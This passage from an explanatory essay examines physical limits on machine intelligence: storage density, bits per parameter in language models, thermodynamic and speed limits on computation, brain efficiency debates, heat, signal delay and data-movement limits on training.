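| Lloyd's maximum | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | A kilogram of radiation in a litre |
| Bekenstein bound | $2 \times 10^{39}$ | An object with the size and mass of a brain |

The last figure depends on the size of the object. If a sphere's radius doubles and its density stays the same, its mass rises eightfold and the bound sixteenfold, so the bound per cubic centimetre doubles. For a single cubic centimetre of brain tissue, the bound would be about a tenth of the figure in the table.

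Denser matter could hold more. Sandberg estimates that white dwarf matter could store up to $10^{29}$ bits per cubic centimetre, with two kinds of carbon nucleus representing 0 and 1. This exceeds Lloyd's maximum only because a cubic centimetre of such matter can weigh a tonne instead of a gram. Sandberg is less sure that it could also process information.

On these assumptions, the memory card stores about 100 times as much information per unit volume as the brain. The comparison favours the card, because synapses also process signals and the brain's volume includes its wiring and blood supply, while a card needs a separate processor to do anything. Still, storage density clearly does not explain why people are more intelligent than memory cards. If information density matters to intelligence, it is more likely to be the density of useful information inside a model.

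### Bits per parameter

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge each parameter can hold. The information in real text is hard to measure, so they invented up to 20 million people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. A birth date chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years carries $\log_2 67{,}200$, or about 16 bits, and all the facts about one person carry about 47 bits. They trained models on biographies of these people and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

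Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits of information, so capacity at that precision could increase at most fourfold.

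The quality of the training data mattered more. When useful text made up only an eighth of the data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge. Marking the useful text with a label cut the loss to a factor of 2. A model with poor factual knowledge may therefore be well short of its capacity, and its developers could improve it without making it larger.

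In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only if it has memorised them. The better its predictions, the fewer bits someone with access to the model needs to encode the strings, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add to what the models could memorise.

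Both results come from small, controlled experiments, and neither gives a universal constant. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since training doesn't always find the best parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with very small models that had to memorise random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. In all three studies, capacity rose roughly linearly with the number of parameters, but the slope depended on the data and the design.

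At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. That is roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Text compresses well, but not nearly that well, so the model can't store all of it and has to learn patterns instead.

In the team's experiments with real text, models mostly memorised until the dataset exceeded their capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model that runs out of room has to share information between examples, which leads it to general rules. This resembles Lawrence's argument that slow communication forced people to form compact ideas. If the researchers' explanation is right, a shortage of storage helps produce intelligence, and a model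 given more room for the same data could memorise more of it and understand it less well.

### The densing law

Developers have also been getting more ability out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters it has and $\hat{N}$ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. To find $\hat{N}$, they trained a family of small reference models, fitted a curve that relates size to prediction error, and fitted a second curve that relates prediction error to test scores. A model that has 2 billion parameters and scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

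The highest density among 29 openly available models doubled about every 3.3 months, as measured by five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release with about 35 percent of the parameters. Existing methods for shrinking a finished model usually lowered its density. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, attributes the gains to better model designs, training methods and data.

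The "densing law" trend cannot last, because at this rate a model with 7 billion parameters would shrink to a single parameter in nine years. The rate also depends on the choice of tests and reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their method works badly near the maximum score on a test, where a slightly better score can imply a much larger reference model. A model that did better than a reference model of any size could do with the same data would have no finite density. Some developers may also have trained their models with these well-known tests in mind.

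The trend doesn't seem to hold for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to details about little-known researchers. Nobody can deduce the year a particular museum opened. Even someone who knows it was between 1525 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits to specify the year, and better reasoning won't supply them. If knowledge of such facts followed the densing law, scores for models of a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a monthly rise of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Model size explained most of the differences in score, and each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by a similar amount.

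Li concludes that skills such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters while facts can't. This fits the capacity measurements well, but it rests on one single-author preprint, and his selection of questions somewhat favoured the result. He dropped questions that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which strengthens the link between size and score. But that filter doesn't obviously explain why release date made so little difference.

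### Is storage what machines lack?

The largest open model in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could hold about $6 \times 10^{12}$ bits, roughly a ninetieth of the above estimate for the brain. Despite this gap, language models can already recall far more facts than any person. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This weakens an argument that someone who holds the plateau view could make, that machines will fall short of people until they close the gap. Either most of the information in synapses serves purposes other than factual knowledge, such as sight and movement, or brains use their storage much less efficiently than language models do.

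If machines needed as much storage as a brain, that would make progress harder but wouldn't set a hard limit. A model with 140 trillion parameters would match the estimate for the brain, and at 16 bits per parameter it would fit on fewer than 300 memory cards. Training and running it would be much harder than storing it. A model can also look facts up in a database, as people do in books, so it doesn't have to keep them all in its parameters.

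Finding the right idea can be far harder than storing it. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a system that looks for the rule behind its observations by trying out possible programs, with no prior knowledge to guide it. If the shortest program that captures the rule is $H$ bits long, the search may take about $2^{H+1}$ steps, even if each trial takes only one step. Özkural cites an estimate by Lloyd that the whole universe may have performed no more than $10^{120}$ operations in its history. Setting the two equal gives

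$$H + 1 = \log_2 10^{120} \approx 399$$

So a blind search using all the computation in the history of the universe would be guaranteed to find a rule only if it was no longer than about 398 bits, or about 50 characters of plain text. A memory card can store 20 billion rules of this length, but a blind search might never find one of them.

Sensible systems, human or machine, build on ideas they already have instead of searching blindly, and Özkural takes his result as a sign of how important this kind of incremental learning is. A learner needs memory to keep its earlier ideas, so storage and search are not completely separate. But the memory it needs grows with the number of ideas, while the computation needed for a blind search doubles with every extra bit in the idea it is looking for. The ability to search well seems to be the scarcest part of intelligence, and storage density does not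 measure it.

The Bekenstein bound rules out infinite intelligence in a finite machine. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes maximum memory density among the limits on self-improving systems. But the bound is far above human level. It is nearly 28 orders of magnitude above the estimated storage density of the brain, about 26 above a memory card and 18 above DNA. Lloyd's maximum is still about 15 orders of magnitude above the card and 7 above DNA. If a superintelligence needed as much storage as a million human brains, today's memory cards could provide it in about ten cubic metres. At one bit per nucleus, the same storage would weigh a twentieth of a gram.

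## How fast and how cheaply can computation run?

A machine that searches for ideas has to compute, and physics limits computation as well as storage. The energy a computer contains limits how fast it can run, and the heat it gives off when it discards information limits how much it can compute with a given power supply.

### Energy and speed

The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state. Every elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, is a change of this kind. A computer can therefore take at most

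$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

steps per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, as in the Bekenstein bound.

A quantum system needs energy to change quickly. A state with one definite energy has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to the energy, but nobody can observe this phase on its own. Change is observable only in a superposition of states whose phases turn at different rates. In an equal superposition of a state with energy 0 and a state with energy $2E$, the average energy is $E$, and after a time $t$ the two phases differ by $2Et/\hbar$. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when this difference reaches half a turn, or $\pi$, at $t = \pi\hbar/2E$. Margolus and Levitin showed that no other superposition with the same average energy does so sooner.

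Lloyd applied this theorem to the same kilogram of matter whose memory he estimated. If all of its mass counts as energy, $E = mc^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, and the limit is

$$\frac{2 \times 9 \times 10^{16}}{\pi \times 1.05 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 5 \times 10^{50} \text{ steps per second}$$

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had reached a similar figure in 1962. He combined $E = mc^2$ with the quantum relation between energy and frequency, and concluded that a system of mass $m$ can process at most $mc^2/h$ bits a second, where $h = 2\pi\hbar$. For one kilogram, Bremermann's limit is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second, a quarter of the figure from the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

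Even a computer running at this limit could not solve some problems in a practical amount of time. If it had the mass of the Earth and could test an encryption key in one step, it would need about two minutes to try every 256-bit key. Trying every 512-bit key would take more than $10^{71}$ years.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but even one electronvolt, a typical energy for an electron in a chemical bond, would allow about $10^{15}$ steps a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, about 500,000 times slower. Heat is a much more pressing obstacle to faster chips. The Margolus–Levitin theorem doesn't determine how much energy a computation must waste as heat, because it limits speed by the energy a computer contains, which the computer could in principle keep and reuse.

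### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified a minimum amount of waste in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

$$Q = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this Landauer limit is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule pays for at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures.

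The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0, so the memory has one possible state instead of two and its entropy falls by $k\ln 2$. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature $T$ means absorbing at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat.

Running the computer colder reduces the heat from each erasure, but on Earth even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

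Ordinary computers erase information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. A computer that adds two $n$-bit numbers and keeps only an $n$-bit answer discards $n$ bits.

### Computing without erasing

A computer could avoid the Landauer limit if it never discarded information. One suitable gate takes two bits, leaves the first alone and flips the second only when the first is 1. Applying the gate again restores the original pair, so the gate loses no information. If the second bit starts at 0, the gate copies the first bit into it.

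Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use a row of these gates to write any number of bits into blank memory with as little heat as one likes. They point out that the memory has to start blank, since clearing anything it previously held releases the usual $kT\ln 2$ of heat per bit, and that the heat from writing approaches zero only as the time taken approaches infinity.

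Long calculations fill memory with intermediate results, but the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to remove them without erasing them. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. This takes extra time and memory. Reversible computing therefore has no fixed minimum energy per operation, but using less energy means running more slowly.

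Whether it will ever be practical is uncertain. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) leaves it out of the forecast because it would require substantial changes to chip design.

### From erasures to FLOP per joule

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, converts the Landauer limit into the units that AI developers use. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them, or 16 bits, and returns one. At least 8 bits disappear, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. With about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures per joule, the limit is

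$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10} = 3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per joule}$$

Forethought puts current hardware at about $10^{13}$ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The choice of 8-bit numbers makes little difference compared with a factor of 3 million. By the same reasoning, 4-bit numbers would roughly double the limit and 16-bit numbers would roughly halve it.

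The assumption of ten erasures matters much more, because it allows for almost no erasure during the calculation itself. In an ordinary chip, a multiplier is a network of gates that discard information at every stage. Ho and colleagues examined a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time, so the researchers took 30 switches per FLOP as a minimum and 3,000 as a high estimate that includes control circuits.

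Each switch also uses more than the Landauer minimum. An energy barrier of only $kT\ln 2$ is so low that heat would keep flipping the bit at random, so Ho and colleagues allow $3 \times 10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ joules per switch, 10 to 350 times the minimum. Combining both ranges gives a midpoint of $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per joule for the transistors alone. This is less than a thousandth of Forethought's limit, even though it counts 4-bit operations, which are simpler than the 8-bit operations Forethought counts.

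Forethought presents its figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude of remaining improvement as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a machine could approach it only if its multipliers were almost completely reversible inside. With ordinary gates, which erase information, the remaining improvement is closer to 3 orders of magnitude.

### What ordinary chips have left

Wires reduce it further. A chip has to charge and discharge the wires between its transistors, and in modern chips this probably uses more energy than the transistors do. Ho and colleagues calculate the energy per FLOP as

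$$E_{\text{wires}} = C_L \times L \times N \times V^2$$

where $C_L$ is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge it takes for each volt), $L$ is the average length of a wire, $N$ is the number of wires charged per FLOP and $V$ is the voltage. Smaller transistors would shorten the wires. Lower voltages would help even more, since halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, but at very low voltages a transistor barely distinguishes on from off. Capacitance per metre had hardly changed in 15 years.

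The researchers repeatedly drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity. Their central estimate for the most efficient possible conventional chip is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit FLOP per joule. A multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

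Newer hardware has used up only a little of this room for improvement. Nvidia's specifications for the B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, imply about $2.25 \times 10^{12}$ 16-bit FLOP per joule, 1.6 times the H100's figure. That leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement. The B200 can also perform about $9 \times 10^{12}$ 4-bit FLOP per joule, close to Forethought's figure for current hardware. Chip makers can't keep gaining efficiency by shortening numbers, because a number needs at least one bit.

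Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, according to work that Ho and colleagues cite. The B200 fits this trend, since Nvidia announced it two years after the H100. A 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings, so at this rate efficiency would reach the central estimate in about 2044.

The same estimate implies a limit on how cheap computation can become. In 2023 an H100 cost $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. If the chip had been free, a dollar would have bought only 11 times as much computation. If it had also been 207 times as efficient, a dollar would have bought about 2,300 times as much. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues assume, that gain would take 19 years.

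These figures apply only to ordinary chips. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs, optical links, analogue circuits, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. If none of these replaces ordinary chips by the 2040s, chip improvements will stop adding to growth in effective compute, although better algorithms and larger data centres could still do so.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

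In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain does with its 20 watts. After consulting more than 30 experts, he judged that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. One of his methods set an upper bound using the Landauer limit, which allows at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ bit erasures a second on 20 watts. The brain can't do more computation than that unless it computes reversibly.

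With $10^{15}$ FLOP a second from 20 watts, the brain achieves $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per joule.

| System | FLOP per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 16-bit operations |
| B200 | $2.25 \times 10^{12}$ | 16-bit operations |
| Human brain | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | Carlsmith's estimate and 20 watts |
| Best possible ordinary chip | $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ | Ho and colleagues' central estimate, 4-bit operations |
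| Landauer limit | $3 \times 10^{19}$ | Forethought's ten erasures per 8-bit operation |

The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. On that estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100. The best possible ordinary chip would be about 100 times as efficient as the brain, and a computer at Forethought's limit would be about 600,000 times as efficient.

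Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the distance was about one order of magnitude for a computer of the brain's size. Hardware could keep improving for decades after machines matched the brain if Yudkowsky was right, but if Cannell was right, machines would use up most of the possible improvement just to reach human level.

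Cannell argues that the brain, which he estimates uses about 10 watts, has little energy left to save. A bit with an energy of 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer minimum, flips by accident 49 percent of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is 1 percent, and reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt. Cannell assumes that a signal uses at least this last amount for roughly every nanometre of wire, which comes to about 1 watt for all the wiring in the brain. He also treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to represent a number as a quantity of charge with 8-bit precision. For all synapses together, this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt.

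*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, disputes each part of this argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analogue. Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 16 erasures, or 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy used to set it moving.

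Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, which do lose all that energy. He accepted that he should have said so more often, but added that almost nobody was working on reversible computing and that it might never be practical. DaemonicSigil objected that appealing to thermodynamics makes a limit sound inescapable, when future engineers might well get round it.

The dispute prompted Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to offer a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The contest drew more than 100 technical comments, according to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, and the winners were DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and Steven Byrnes. Gietelink Oldenziel judged entries by whether they offered new technical arguments, so the result doesn't settle who was right. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect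 losses*, Byrnes rejected the claim that losses in chip wiring are already close to their minimum, though he didn't think the question mattered directly to the risk from AI.

DaemonicSigil has the better argument on thermodynamics. If the brain worked at the Landauer limit, each of its $10^{14}$ synapses would erase 70 million bits a second, but Cannell himself estimates that a synapse is active only about once every two seconds. Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel made a similar point about nerves that control muscles, and thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit.

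The two sides' estimates for ordinary chips are much closer. Cannell thought the graphics chips of 2021 could improve by one or two orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues, including Erdil, estimated that the H100 could improve by 2.3 orders of magnitude.

Even if Cannell were entirely right, his argument would limit only how much thinking a machine can do per joule, and machines can use more energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, which would cost about a fifth of a cent an hour at the electricity price Ho and colleagues use. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power would use $2 of electricity an hour, still less than most skilled workers earn. A one-gigawatt data centre with the brain's efficiency could do the work of 50 million brains, so energy efficiency alone wouldn't stop machines from doing as much thinking as a very large organisation.

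But heat would affect how such a machine could be built. Cannell calculates that a computer as efficient as the brain but a million times faster would give off about 10 megawatts of heat. If it were the size of a brain, it would be much hotter than the surface of the Sun. Designers would have to spread the machine out to cool it, so signals would have to travel further. Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades because the Earth can get rid of only a limited amount (*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). They don't calculate how much computation would be too much, so their essay gives no reason to place that limit near human level.

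### Dettmers and Fu

In 2025 two researchers who specialise in making AI run efficiently drew opposite conclusions about AGI from current hardware. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that discussions of AGI usually neglect the physical reality of computation. Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI answered with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. The two debated on The MAD Podcast in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

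Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, sees moving data to and from memory as a central constraint. Most computers keep their memory separate from their processor, so the processor often has to wait for data, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck. Moving the data also takes a lot of energy. According to Ho and colleagues, reading a 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 80 picojoules (5 per bit), while a 16-bit operation takes only 0.15 picojoules, about 500 times less. Chips save energy by using each number many times before fetching the next one, but some tasks allow less reuse than others.

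Fu replied that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. According to his employer's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the operations their chips could perform, and finished models often use less than 10 percent when answering questions. Fu expected further gains from 4-bit training. He also pointed out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, because developers had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips. Together AI has a commercial interest in this view.

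The two sets of facts are compatible, since chips sit idle partly because they are waiting for memory. They also imply less than either man's title suggests. Perfect use of the chips would make training five times more productive, a one-time gain worth about eight months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Dettmers's constraint makes computation more expensive but doesn't rule out human-level machines. A single H100 already performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain. Cannell notes that a graphics chip in 2021 had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network, but that about 1,000 of them together could hold one and run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

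### How much can a machine learn per joule?

FLOP per joule measures how efficiently a machine does arithmetic, but an intelligent machine also has to learn. Takahashi and Hayashi extend the Landauer limit to learning. If a machine reuses its memory and gives off heat $Q$ while it learns, the new information about its environment that it can retain, $\Delta I$, satisfies

$$\Delta I \leq \frac{Q}{kT\ln 2}$$

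At room temperature, a machine can therefore learn at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule. The condition about memory is needed because a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could learn by copying reversibly, with almost no heat.

Current models are far from this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger one took an estimated $4.4 \times 10^9$ joules more to train. Because it predicts text better, it could compress a test text of a billion tokens into $4.5 \times 10^8$ fewer bits. The extra training therefore gained about 0.1 bits per joule, 21 orders of magnitude below the limit.

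That figure is proportional to the length of the test text, but a different method gives a similar answer. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the larger model's extra 590 million parameters could hold about $2 \times 10^9$ bits, or 0.5 bits for each extra joule. Neither method measures exactly what Takahashi and Hayashi's limit restricts, but no reasonable choice of method would close a gap of that size.

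As developers scale up training, each extra joule improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute this to how learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses such as idle chips, data movement and cooling. Thermodynamics will not be the reason if AI progress levels off in the next few years.

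## Do signal delays limit the size of a thinking system?

A larger computer can hold more memory and processors, but signals take longer to cross it. Designers can shorten the distance by packing the parts more tightly, but then heat has less surface through which to escape. No signal can travel faster than light, so every design has some delay, which matters more as processors get faster.

### Size against speed

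Sandberg, in his 1999 study of planet-sized computers, measures delay by the number of processing steps that pass while a signal crosses the system:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time per step}}$$

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a millisecond. A neuron's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so $S$ is about 1. Light travels 300 kilometres in the same time. A machine that worked at the brain's pace but sent signals at the speed of light could therefore be 300 kilometres wide, with delays no longer than a brain's.

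If the machine's steps are 1,000 times shorter, its width has to shrink by the same factor to keep $S$ at 1.

| Speed relative to the brain | Greatest width with $S = 1$ | Brains that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 km | $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1,000 | 300 m | 27 billion |
| 10,000 | 30 m | 27 million |
| 1,000,000 | 30 cm | 27 |

If the whole machine has to stay in step, its maximum volume falls with the cube of its speed, while the work each processor does rises only in proportion to speed. At the same density of processors, a machine that runs 1,000 times faster can have only a billionth of the volume and does a millionth as much work in total. But even at 10,000 times the brain's speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares used to illustrate what physics allows, there is room for 27 million brains.

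Keeping $S$ at 1 is also stricter than necessary. The human mind as a whole acts on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth, before delays slowed it down. People can react quickly because small regions of the brain do most of the processing locally, and the slower, higher levels only regulate them. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be much larger without losing its unity, although its highest levels would be slow.

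### Heat

Cooling restricts a compact machine much sooner than delay does. The heat a machine produces grows with its volume, but the surface that sheds the heat grows only with the square of its width. For a solid ball that produces $P$ watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating into space, the greatest possible radius is

$$r = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where $T$ is the highest temperature it can stand and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. The brain produces about 16,000 watts per cubic metre. At 1,000 kelvins, roughly the most that Sandberg expects molecular machinery to survive, a ball with the brain's power density could have a radius of about 11 metres, enough room for 4 million brains. At 600 kelvins, where simulated molecular gears may begin to fail, the radius drops to 1.4 metres, which leaves room for about 9,000.

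These figures are far below the 300 kilometres that delay would allow, but they are for a poor design. Sandberg points out that a sphere is the worst shape for cooling, and that engineers could pump coolant out to large radiators or spread the machine over many separate parts. Either change would make signals travel farther, but light-speed signals leave ample room for that unless the machine also has to run very fast.

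### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg sketches three enormous computers to illustrate these trade-offs. In the table, $S$ is the number of steps that pass while a signal travels between distant parts.

| Design | Radius | $S$ | Bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, a diamond planet | 9,000 km | $4 \times 10^{10}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Uranos, a swarm around a star | 150 million km | $7 \times 10^{14}$ | $8 \times 10^{45}$ |
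| Chronos, a ball of quark matter | 100 km | $3 \times 10^{20}$ | $7 \times 10^{53}$ |

Zeus is close to the maximum size for a solid diamond ball. Beyond a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, such a ball's own gravity would crush the bonds between its atoms. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the mass, but it would also double the signal delays.

Each of Zeus's processing nodes is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in a picosecond, which is the length of one processing step. Most links between nodes are short, and only 1 percent reach distant parts of the planet. Even so, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Zeus therefore consists mostly of cable, covered by a layer of processors 1,350 metres thick, much as the brain's cortex surrounds its wiring. To keep Zeus at 4 kelvins, Sandberg limits its heat to about 10 gigawatts,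 so nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible.

Uranos can use a star's energy and has plenty of surface for cooling, but its signals take 11 minutes on average. Chronos is by far the smallest of the three and has the highest $S$, because its steps are as short as nuclear reactions. It is also the most speculative, since nobody knows whether matter that dense can hold stable structures, and Sandberg doubts that its performance would justify building it.

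These are thought experiments, but Zeus makes it hard to believe that signal delays could keep machine intelligence near human level. Light would cross it in 0.06 seconds, so a computer with nearly twice the Earth's mass could in principle respond as a whole faster than a person can.

### Moving data during training

Delays matter much sooner in training AI models. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculated how large a training run could get before communication within and between chips limited it.

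Developers spread a training run over tens of thousands of chips. They can give each chip different training examples, different layers of the model, different slices of a layer's arithmetic or different specialised parts of the model, known as experts. Dividing the work more finely gives each chip smaller pieces, which it processes less efficiently. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ multiplications a second on 8-bit numbers, each with an addition, but its main memory can move only $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second, and the links between chips are slower still. To stay busy, the chip has to do about 299 multiplications for every byte it moves to or from memory. When it multiplies two square grids of numbers, this requires grids at least 896 numbers wide. With smaller grids, the chip spends part of its time idle while data moves.

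For a three-month training run on systems of eight H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP as the point where chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data. That was about 100 times the largest training run when they wrote, and developers would reach it in about three years if training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, as the researchers assumed. Faster chips don't necessarily raise the limit. The formula gives a slightly higher one, $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, for the older A100 systems, because the H100 system computes about three times as fast but its network carries only twice as many numbers per second. The researchers estimate that specialised high-bandwidth links already on sale in 2024 would raise the limit to about $10^{30}$ FLOP.

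Developers who passed this point could still train larger models by buying more chips and accepting the waste, but latency, the minimum delay of each operation, eventually makes extra chips useless. A model trains on text in batches, and each batch can start only after the update from the previous one. Within a batch, the layers run in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, which requires 400 consecutive multiplications per batch, and allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication. A batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

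Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion such batches. With 4 million tokens in each, the model can read $8.8 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for $4.4 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the largest possible run is

$$6 \times 4.4 \times 10^{14} \times 8.8 \times 10^{15} \approx 2 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

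This is more than 100,000 times the largest run of 2024. The researchers expected developers to reach the barrier about seven years later if growth continued.

The distance between chips accounts for little of this delay. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, further than most signals inside a data centre need to go. A chip takes about half of the 9 microseconds to complete even a tiny multiplication, and network equipment accounts for most of the rest. Engineers could reduce both. Because a longer run allows both a larger model and more text, the limit rises with the square of the number of batches that fit into the run. Cutting the delay to a tenth would raise the limit 100-fold, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider about the most that better connections could achieve. Extending the run from three months to a year would raise it 16-fold.

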